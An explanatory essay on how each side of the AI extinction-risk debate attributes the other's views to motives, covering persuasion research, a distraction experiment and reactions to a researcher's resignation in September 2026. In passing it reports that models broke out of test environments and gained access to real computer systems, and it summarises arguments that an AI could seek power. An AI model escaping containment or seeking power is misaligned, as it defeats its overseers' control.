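# Psychologizing Opponents in the AI Risk Debate and Its Effect on Persuasion

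## What psychologizing is and who does it in the AI debate

Psychologizing means attributing someone's view to motive, emotion or group membership instead of addressing the view itself. It occurs in most long public disputes and is common in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Opponents accuse people who warn of that danger of trying to attract investment or having joined a cult, and accuse people who doubt it of being in denial or protecting their money.

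In two magazine articles from September 2026, each side of the debate makes the accusation against the other. Both articles criticize the other camp in their headlines, before discussing AI itself. Early that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Coxon wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips human ability, and gambling with people's lives. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) complained that many progressive critics were "reflexively dismissing" such alarms as marketing. Two days later, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour explained the alarms as the industry's way of declaring its own work supremely important.

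Neither writer only psychologizes. Futrelle also recounts security incidents, and Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. So the word "psychologizing" fits a particular move in an argument better than a whole article, let alone a person.

### Drawing the line

A rough test for psychologizing is to remove the diagnosis and see whether any answer to the original claim remains. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is close to pure psychologizing. It calls the extinction warning nonsense and moves straight on to "so why do people say it?", a pattern C. S. Lewis called Bulverism. But it then lists earlier predictions of famine and overpopulation that failed, and a bad track record for forecasts of doom is at least a reason for doubt.

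Participants also disagree about what counts as psychologizing. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recounts accusing Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, of personal attacks. Pinker denied it and replied that he had mainly offered arguments for why AI might not be so dangerous.

Someone who psychologizes an opponent can say that the opponent is lying or, more mildly, that the opponent is sincere but self-deceived. The milder charge usually rests on motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants for other reasons. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described people as asking whether they *can* believe a welcome claim, but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. This requires no dishonesty, and people generally don't notice themselves doing it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon by writing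 that people there "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. His statement is decent evidence against the charge of lying, but not against the charge of self-deception. Seymour, who grants in Jacobin that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, can therefore accept it without giving up his article's thesis.

A claim about a warning's effects is different from a claim about the motives behind it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. That could be true even if the people giving the warnings had good motives, and checking it would mean looking at investment rather than anyone's character.

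People confuse psychologizing with four other things, including plain insults and challenges to someone's competence. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, quotes a post in which Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a long-running "PR game". "Bullshit" is only an insult, but "PR game" is psychologizing because it offers a reason why people say AI is risky. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, reproduces a challenge to competence, a reply to Coxon from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised at such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer's remark is about Coxon's knowledge, so it can be answered with facts, and Marcus points out that Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

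Disclosing a financial interest is harder to separate from psychologizing, because the same writer often moves from one to the other within a paragraph. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes how the researcher Parker Thayer linked accounts that amplified Coxon's post to funding networks backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Both men are investors in Anthropic, which anyone can check and a reader may reasonably want to know. Thayer went on to suspect a "well-funded PR operation", and Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op". Those are claims about intention, which a list of shareholdings can't establish. Ough adds that Musk owns an AI company too, which is just as worth knowing but doesn't show whether he is right.

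Research into why people believe what they do isn't necessarily psychologizing. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions that guests reached on the Lex Fridman podcast, and explicitly makes no claims about why speakers argue as they do. Other studies look for psychological causes, such as whether anxious people rate AI as riskier. Such a study still isn't psychologizing if it measures the trait instead of guessing at it, includes both believers and doubters, and leaves open who is right. It becomes psychologizing when someone cites the finding as though it settled whether AI is dangerous.

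### The camps

*The concerned* are people who publicly say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. According to an Agence France-Presse guide to the dispute, eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), most of the people sounding the alarm come from AI companies, universities or both. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Other people worry privately. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.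 Presumably few of those respondents have campaigned about it, so their survey answers alone don't place them among the concerned.

*The skeptics* doubt the danger for reasons that have little in common. Some doubt AI's abilities. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that it began as a marketing label in a 1950s grant proposal. Other skeptics expect AI to be powerful but manageable. Many of them want faster development, including, according to eNCA, the investor Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. But a skeptic can expect AI to be manageable without wanting to speed it up. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed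 a great deal without becoming anything like a separate species.

Another group puts present harms first. Branko Marcetic does so in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), and Phillips lists the usual concerns: surveillance, data theft, data centres' use of energy and water, and bad working conditions for data workers in poorer countries. Researchers are similarly split between "AI ethics", which studies harms such as bias in deployed systems, and "AI safety", which gives more attention to loss of control. Many ethics researchers also argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting.

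These camps overlap a good deal. Bender doubts AI's abilities and is also a prominent critic of its present harms. Marcus rejects the forecast of extinction by 2030, thinks AI is doing damage now, accuses the leading companies of hubris, and defends Coxon against what he calls attempts at character assassination. Musk helped found OpenAI because he feared where AI was heading, signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause, now owns an AI developer, and talks of psy ops. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which Jacobin published eight days before Seymour's article, treats existential risk and corporate power as parts of one problem.

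*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Yet 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had published work touching both. That figure probably overstates how many people really work on both, because the study sorted papers by keyword and a single term from the other field's list was enough to make a paper "mixed". Still, a critic who diagnoses "the safety people" or "the ethics people" as a bloc will misdescribe a fair number of them.

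Another way to sort people is by their premises. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) classifies them by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the institutions and habits that slow such changes. This places many AI chief executives near some of the industry's fiercest critics, since both expect superintelligence to overcome these obstacles.

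### Three audiences

An accusation about motive reaches the *target* (the person accused), the *onlooker* (the undecided listener) and the accuser's *own side*. Onlookers are usually the largest group by far. The post in which Coxon announced his resignation had 169 million views and about 20,000 replies when Osterhout reproduced it, or about 8,500 views per reply. One person can account for several views, and many of those who replied were undecided too, but the people arguing were clearly a small fraction of the audience.

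The three are in different positions to judge the accusation. The target has inside knowledge. When Hubinger reads that warnings like his are a publicity stunt, he can compare the charge with his own mind, and what he mostly learns is that the accuser has got something wrong. Targets may even hear a charge that nobody made. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI*, report that people who use AI tools take criticism of the tools to mean that users are "bad people", although the two writers say they are aiming at the systems and the companies. (This is an impression from their own arguments with people, not a measurement.)

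An onlooker can't know what Hubinger is thinking and mostly can't check the technical case either. Ordinary people have practice judging motives, so a diagnosis of motives may be the explanation they can most easily use. It can also look like a way to avoid the argument, particularly when it fits the facts badly. Futrelle makes that complaint about the marketing theory, saying nobody explained how an employee who denounces a company when leaving is advertising it.

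The accuser's allies need no persuading, but a diagnosis gives them an explanation for why apparently clever people disagree with them. Repeating it is also an easy way to show loyalty. But allies can object. The day after Seymour's article, Jacobin published Phillips's reply to the left's charge of "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's inflated claims by treating them as a danger. Phillips wrote that the plausibility of that charge "should not substitute for examining evidence."

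So a tactic can please allies, win over a few bystanders and make the target impossible to persuade. Whether it worked depends on which of them the accuser wanted to influence. Koçak and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they offer their analysis to observers and policymakers and are less hopeful about the disputants.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Asking readers of Seymour's article what they think of AI risk would reveal little about the article's influence, because people choose what they read and many of his readers already doubted the danger. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to see different messages. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in politics, education and everything else, so any later difference between them is due to the message.

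The choice of comparison group matters as much as random assignment. If one group reads a psychological diagnosis of people worried about AI and another reads nothing, the experimenter can tell whether the diagnosis lowers worry, but not whether a plain answer to the argument would have lowered it more. A better design has separate groups for the diagnosis alone, the answer alone and both together.

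Many experimenters also measure attitudes before and after the message. Comparing each participant with their own earlier answers removes much of the noise from lasting differences between people. But participants may repeat their first answer to stay consistent, or guess what the study is about. Before-and-after figures can also easily mislead if there is no control group. A survey that asked about AI risk on 7 September 2026 and again a week later would have measured the effect of the uproar over Coxon along with that of any message the researchers had sent.

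To compare studies that use different questions, researchers convert results to an effect size. The usual one, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores:

*d* = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average. If people rate their worry about AI from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is 25, and the average is 55 among those who saw the message and 50 among those who didn't, then *d* is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that about 58% of those who saw the message score above the average of those who didn't. That share would be 50% with no effect and about 69% with a *d* of 0.5.

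Small effects take large studies to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2 by the usual statistical standard, an experimenter who measures attitudes only once needs roughly 400 people in each group. Detecting a *d* of 0.5 takes about 65 per group. A study with 50 people per group that finds "no effect" is therefore weak evidence against a small one. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If a message calms half its readers and alarms the other half equally, *d* is zero.

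Even a solid effect size is based on answers to a questionnaire, usually given minutes after participants see the message. Some participants give the answer they think the researcher wants or their political side expects, and opinions that shift in a survey often drift back. In stronger studies, researchers question the same people again weeks later or track actions that take effort, such as donating or writing to a legislator. The choice of question also matters. A reader can trust Coxon less after an attack but fear AI as much as before, and a study that measured only trust would count that attack as a success.

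## The diagnoses made of people who warn about AI

Critics who explain away warnings about AI usually say that the people giving them are selling a product, belong to something like a cult, work for a paid campaign, or are expressing their own fears and self-image. Many add that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes. This last claim is about the effect of the warnings rather than the motives behind them, and experimenters have tested it.

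### Selling the product

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021, mainly to describe academics and journalists who took companies' promises at face value and turned them into threats. In Vice's interview with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the presenters applied the idea to AI and joked that people tell you a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

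Richard Seymour's argument in Jacobin is bolder because he accuses insiders. He argues that anyone who says a machine could end the human race is also saying that it is enormously powerful, which attracts investors. The danger then becomes a reason to build the machine, since careless developers will get there first if careful ones hold back. Seymour uses this to explain why people would work on something they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone. He points out that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

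*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, focuses more on authority than money. Ball argues that the industry has exploited old stories about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so journalists rarely ask where the claims come from. His example is a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the technology companies now seem to believe the myth themselves.

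The industry didn't start the story it is accused of imposing, though companies may have profited from it later. Ball mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. By Seymour's own account, the fear helped to create OpenAI.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction had increased investment. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.) Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation and would also explain the growth in worry. They add that the tobacco and energy industries tended to play down their risks. In 2024, whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive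 agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety, which, if true, suggests the company did not think warnings were good for business.

More recent evidence is mixed. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that stocks slipped on 14 September 2026 at the prospect of a slower build-out of AI, two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for one. But that was a single morning's trading, and investors were worried about demand for chips and building materials. Anthropic might still gain from a reputation for caution, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

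Some skeptics doubt that the alarm helps the companies. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, is sure that AI will not exterminate humanity but thinks the idea that it could may strengthen the movement against big technology companies. Phillips accepts much of the case for suspicion, because Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom, from the Y2K computer bug to the Large Hadron Collider, came to nothing. But Phillips replies that there really are wolves in the story of the boy who cried wolf, so a skeptic still has to look at the evidence.

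### A cult or a substitute religion

In 2023 the Washington Post quoted critics who said that claims about AI extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". Some resemblances are obvious. People who make these claims expect a superhuman intelligence to arrive, perhaps within years, and to bring either extinction or an end to disease and poverty. They have their own jargon, such as "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Seymour, in Jacobin, calls the feared catastrophe the "dark obverse" of the singularity, the hoped-for moment when AI starts improving itself faster than people can follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the subculture known as the Rationalists, has put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5%. He also hopes that a safe version would one day help humanity settle other solar systems.

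The charge often extends to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the uses of money and time that do the most good. Many of them decided that AI safety was one, and the movement has been a major source of the field's money and recruits.

*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper about public discussion of risk, answers this kind of dismissal with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. So a critic has to argue that the probability is extremely low, not just call the danger hypothetical or say that its believers sound religious.

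Another reply is that many people who worry about AI never belonged to the subculture. Hinton spent decades working on neural networks and was in his seventies when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The comparison with religion may help explain how the idea spread among young programmers in California, but it does little to explain Hinton's concern.

People who warn about AI also disagree in public about how large the danger is. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, cites estimates by the blogger Scott Alexander of between one in five and one in three, far below Yudkowsky's. This disagreement counts a little against the idea that they are a cult whose members repeat what a leader tells them, though members of real religions also disagree about many things. Better evidence would be how the movement treats people who leave it or say they have changed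 their minds.

### A paid campaign, or a bid to shut out rivals

Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had questioned the motives of safety groups in the same week. Each alleged that certain advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. The groups replied that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics. Kwon's allegation is hard to reconcile with the view that such groups do OpenAI's marketing.

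The accusation against Coxon was more specific. He had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation, but in Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026), unnamed sources said that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that these overlapped with Coxon's announcement. The conservative site RedState took up the story the next day in Smith's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026).

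If the sources are right, Coxon's denial was misleading, and readers have reason to be warier of what he says about himself. Advance bookings for Soares would also suggest that somebody planned the publicity. But publicists also arrange interviews for people who sincerely believe what they say. To show that money produced the warning, a reporter would need evidence that someone paid Coxon to hold or state a view he otherwise wouldn't have.

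Other critics focus on the influence that safety experts could gain rather than any one payment. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares these experts to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation, and describes both as partisans posing as neutral experts. Its main target is METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Evaluators do have a conflict of interest, because a law requiring outside evaluation would give them work and influence. The foundation also objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR tests models well.

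In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Safety tests and legal paperwork cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so strict rules can protect established companies from new competitors. Developers who give their models away have even less revenue to cover the cost. In September 2026, Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop". According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, they tied it to the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI.

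Swoboda and colleagues reply that technology executives were only some of the signatories of a 2023 statement on extinction risk. Academics and civil society groups also signed, and many of them had nothing to gain from shutting out start-ups. The theory also fits some proposals much better than others. A licensing scheme could well favour companies that already have large legal departments. But the bill Phillips describes, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, which the largest companies are trying to build. A critic can read either proposal and work out who would be worse off, whatever its supporters' motives are.

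### Fear, status and worldview

Steven Pinker, who wrote skeptically about AI catastrophe in the 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, has suggested that people who fear AI are projecting. Ambitious humans want to dominate others, so people imagine that a very intelligent machine would want to as well. This diagnosis involves neither money nor dishonesty, and it is partly an argument, because a system can be intelligent without wanting power. People who worry about AI reply, in Swoboda and colleagues' summary, that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and acquires resources, so it could seek power without any human-like ambition.

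Pinker's November 2026 essay opens with a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The scenario comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write. Pinker jokes that Alexander's estimates make human extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The joke ridicules the estimates without psychologizing Alexander. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake, but Pinker declined because he considers competitive debates a poor way to find the truth.

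People can use status to explain the same belief about AI in opposite ways. Ball suggests that AI developers think their product is dangerous because they think they are geniuses. One could just as easily say that clever people fear losing their standing to a cleverer machine. When vanity and insecurity explain the same belief equally well, there is little reason to accept either explanation without evidence about the particular person.

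A milder diagnosis is that the warning belongs to a worldview in which assumptions about intelligence, ways of reading evidence, methods of prediction and values support one another, so people who accept most of it may not notice that one part is weak. This is probably true of many people who warn about AI and of many who think it will turn out like electricity, so it doesn't favour either side. It also doesn't explain why people change sides. Yudkowsky, for example, originally wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence but turned against the idea after studying it more closely.

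### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) warns that the industry is using the threat of apocalypse to misdirect opposition and regulation. A 2023 Nature editorial made a similar complaint. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin, also worries that exaggerating AI's abilities encourages hospitals and armies to use it before it is ready, and makes inexperienced users more likely to accept its mistakes.

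Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus on laws about future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
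3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Against the claim about politicians, they point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Against the second premise, they argue that attention isn't a fixed quantity, and that worrying about one danger can lead people to notice others. They concede there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

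They published this in January 2025, and the claim about politicians has become stronger since then. Sanders and Casar have proposed the kind of law about future AI that the argument predicts, but that doesn't show that their proposal displaced a law about present harms.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and recorded their hypotheses in advance.

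The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, each on a different topic: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. All participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

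The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed. The *p* value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

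| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
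| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one of those is statistically convincing. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third study. If the fall is real, it may be because losing a job seems less serious to someone who has just read about extinction. In the third study, people in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

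This is fairly good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. People worried about AI have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with the Rationalists, said that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The post also complained that Hoes had called extinction fears "sci-fi doom" when publicising the paper, and argued that any bias she had would have worked against the result.

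But participants read only a few headlines once, and they could rate both kinds of risk highly. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so talk of extinction could take time and money from other causes even if voters remained just as worried about them. To test that, researchers would have to follow bills, grants and news coverage over several years. Hoes and Gilardi also did not test Marcetic's worry that people trust AI too much when they use it.

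### The resignation and the backlash

The events of September 2026 prompted all of these charges within about two weeks. People were already uneasy. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems.

On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said both cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Anticipating the accusation of hype, he wrote that the fears inside the companies were not a "marketing stunt". According to Fortune, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The next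 day, Sanders argued that the people building the technology were admitting the danger.

Politicians and executives followed, and public concern rose. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed over the weekend that slowing down was worthwhile, and wanted the government to help with international coordination.

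President Donald Trump responded on Monday 14 September in a series of posts quoted by ABC News. He called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", compared it to climate change and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu reported that Trump then phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at the *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Trump promised the audience over Huang's phone that "the robots will not be taking over."

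Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. This is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture, which critics of the warnings were also making that month. If the rules would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies can't be asking for them in order to crush their competitors.

### Who was behind the backlash?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting these attacks. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine were circulating before September and spiked after Coxon resigned.

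Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. Johnston names the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the *All-In* podcast, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. Some commentators with no known links to the industry also posted heavily, and a few people on the left joined in because they think fears about AI are industry hype.

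Johnston's method is better at showing who took part than whether anyone organised it. Johnston looked for accounts that were making these attacks, so the sample can't show what share of all critics have ties to the industry. A keyword search also misses people who made the same points in other words. The sudden spike is weak evidence of coordination, because widely shared news of a resignation will make thousands of people post at once without anyone telling them to. Comparing how quickly Coxon's supporters started posting would help test this. The point about liability law is an ordinary policy argument, which people can make without attacking anyone's motives.

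Johnston also has a side in this dispute. He founded The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to be safer and more open, and its publication, Model Republic, published the analysis. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. But he answers the charge of a paid campaign by saying that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets." Even if he is right, readers can't learn from this how dangerous AI is, and whether such charges should count at all is a separate question.

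Model Republic later found evidence of payment, which is more informative than a spike in tweets. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, concluded that companies or political groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't name a sponsor, but one named Build American AI, a group linked to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and to Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

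## The diagnoses made of people who doubt the danger

People who warn about AI have four main explanations for why others doubt the danger. They say skeptics are shutting out a frightening thought, protecting their income, defending their profession, or afraid of looking foolish. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. One of the field's pioneers has described his own past resistance, and another researcher has said that admitting to worry was risky, but most of the claims about academics, artists and the general public are guesswork.

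### A frightening thought

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, explains denial of the danger in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It says people generally assume that technology is easy to control, that sensible people are in charge and that their children will grow old. A warning of extinction contradicts these assumptions and causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of facing ideas that conflict with one's beliefs. People can relieve the discomfort by finding another reason why scientists are worried, for example that technology companies pay them or that they have joined a cult. If so, the accusations of hype and cult membership are symptoms of fear. PauseAI asks its supporters to be patient with people who react like this, because they aren't stupid and aren't doing it on purpose.

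Much of PauseAI's evidence comes from other disasters. It says that about 80% of people in a disaster show "normalcy bias", the expectation that life will carry on as usual. Survivors of the September 11 attacks waited six minutes on average before evacuating the towers, and about 1,000 first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks. People can be slow to react to real danger, but they are slow to react to false alarms too, so these delays are little help in judging whether AI is dangerous or whether a particular skeptic is in denial. It is also hard to think of a reaction that would count against the diagnosis, since PauseAI treats ridicule, disbelief and counter-accusations as signs of it.

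PauseAI has better evidence in an interview with Yoshua Bengio, who took years to accept other people's warnings about AI. Bengio said that he and Geoffrey Hinton had not thought about the danger earlier because it is hard on the ego to accept that something you have worked on for decades might threaten humanity. "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it," he said. The admission is more believable because it is unflattering. Still, people who change their minds often judge their old views harshly, and Bengio could only guess that other researchers had felt the same. Hinton has described his own change of mind differently. According to Fortune (2026), he told the New York Times when he left Google in 2023 that he used to think such AI was still a long way off. That sounds more like someone responding to new evidence than someone coming out of denial.

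A related diagnosis is about pride in being human. The technologist Louis Rosenberg compares the public's reaction to AI to grief. He argues that people begin with denial because they are afraid that machines will overtake human intelligence. Mind Matters (2026) replied that people do play down frightening facts, but that "denialism" means rejecting established facts. It also complained that Rosenberg cited nobody who had made the dismissive remarks he was explaining.

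Many skeptics don't seem to hold very comforting beliefs. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) says the press's interest in doomsday distracts from something he considers much deadlier, the collapse of the agencies that are supposed to protect the public. That view isn't reassuring, though failing regulators may be easier to accept than extinction.

### Money

The novelist Upton Sinclair wrote that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applies this to researchers and executives whose careers, funding and stock options depend on developing AI without interference. He thinks they reasonably fear that admitting any danger would lead to expensive safety work, a moratorium or a ban. He compares them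 to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe, and to oil companies that rejected the link between fossil fuels and climate change "despite knowing better".

It is much harder to show that owning stock changed a researcher's mind than to check whether the researcher owns it. The oil companies look so bad because they knew better, and Yampolskiy offers no similar evidence about AI companies. Jacob Coxon came closer in a post that Marcus reproduces, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. But this is one person's report, it names nobody, and it describes people who soften their warnings rather than people who say there is no danger. The payments to influencers that Model Republic traced are firmer evidence, but they show only that somebody bought posts.

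Alexander argues that experts who work for AI companies and those who don't are equally concerned about the danger, relying on the 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers, in which 72% also wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander uses this to defend worried experts against the charge of serving their employers, but it also counts against the idea that skeptics doubt the danger because of who pays them. If money decided what experts believed, those at AI companies should worry less than the others. The evidence isn't conclusive, because worried researchers may have chosen to work at companies like Anthropic, which would hide any effect of the pay in reducing their concern.

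### Threatened professions

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of faculty and students at Boston University that includes the philosopher Joshua May, argue in an essay that AI threatens the income and status of academics like themselves, and of writers and artists. They say that people in these groups become anxious and angry and then accept weak arguments against AI. In their account, commentators get attention for supplying those arguments. Other people join in because opposing AI has become a way to show that they are on the right side, and anyone who disagrees risks a pile-on. The essay quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

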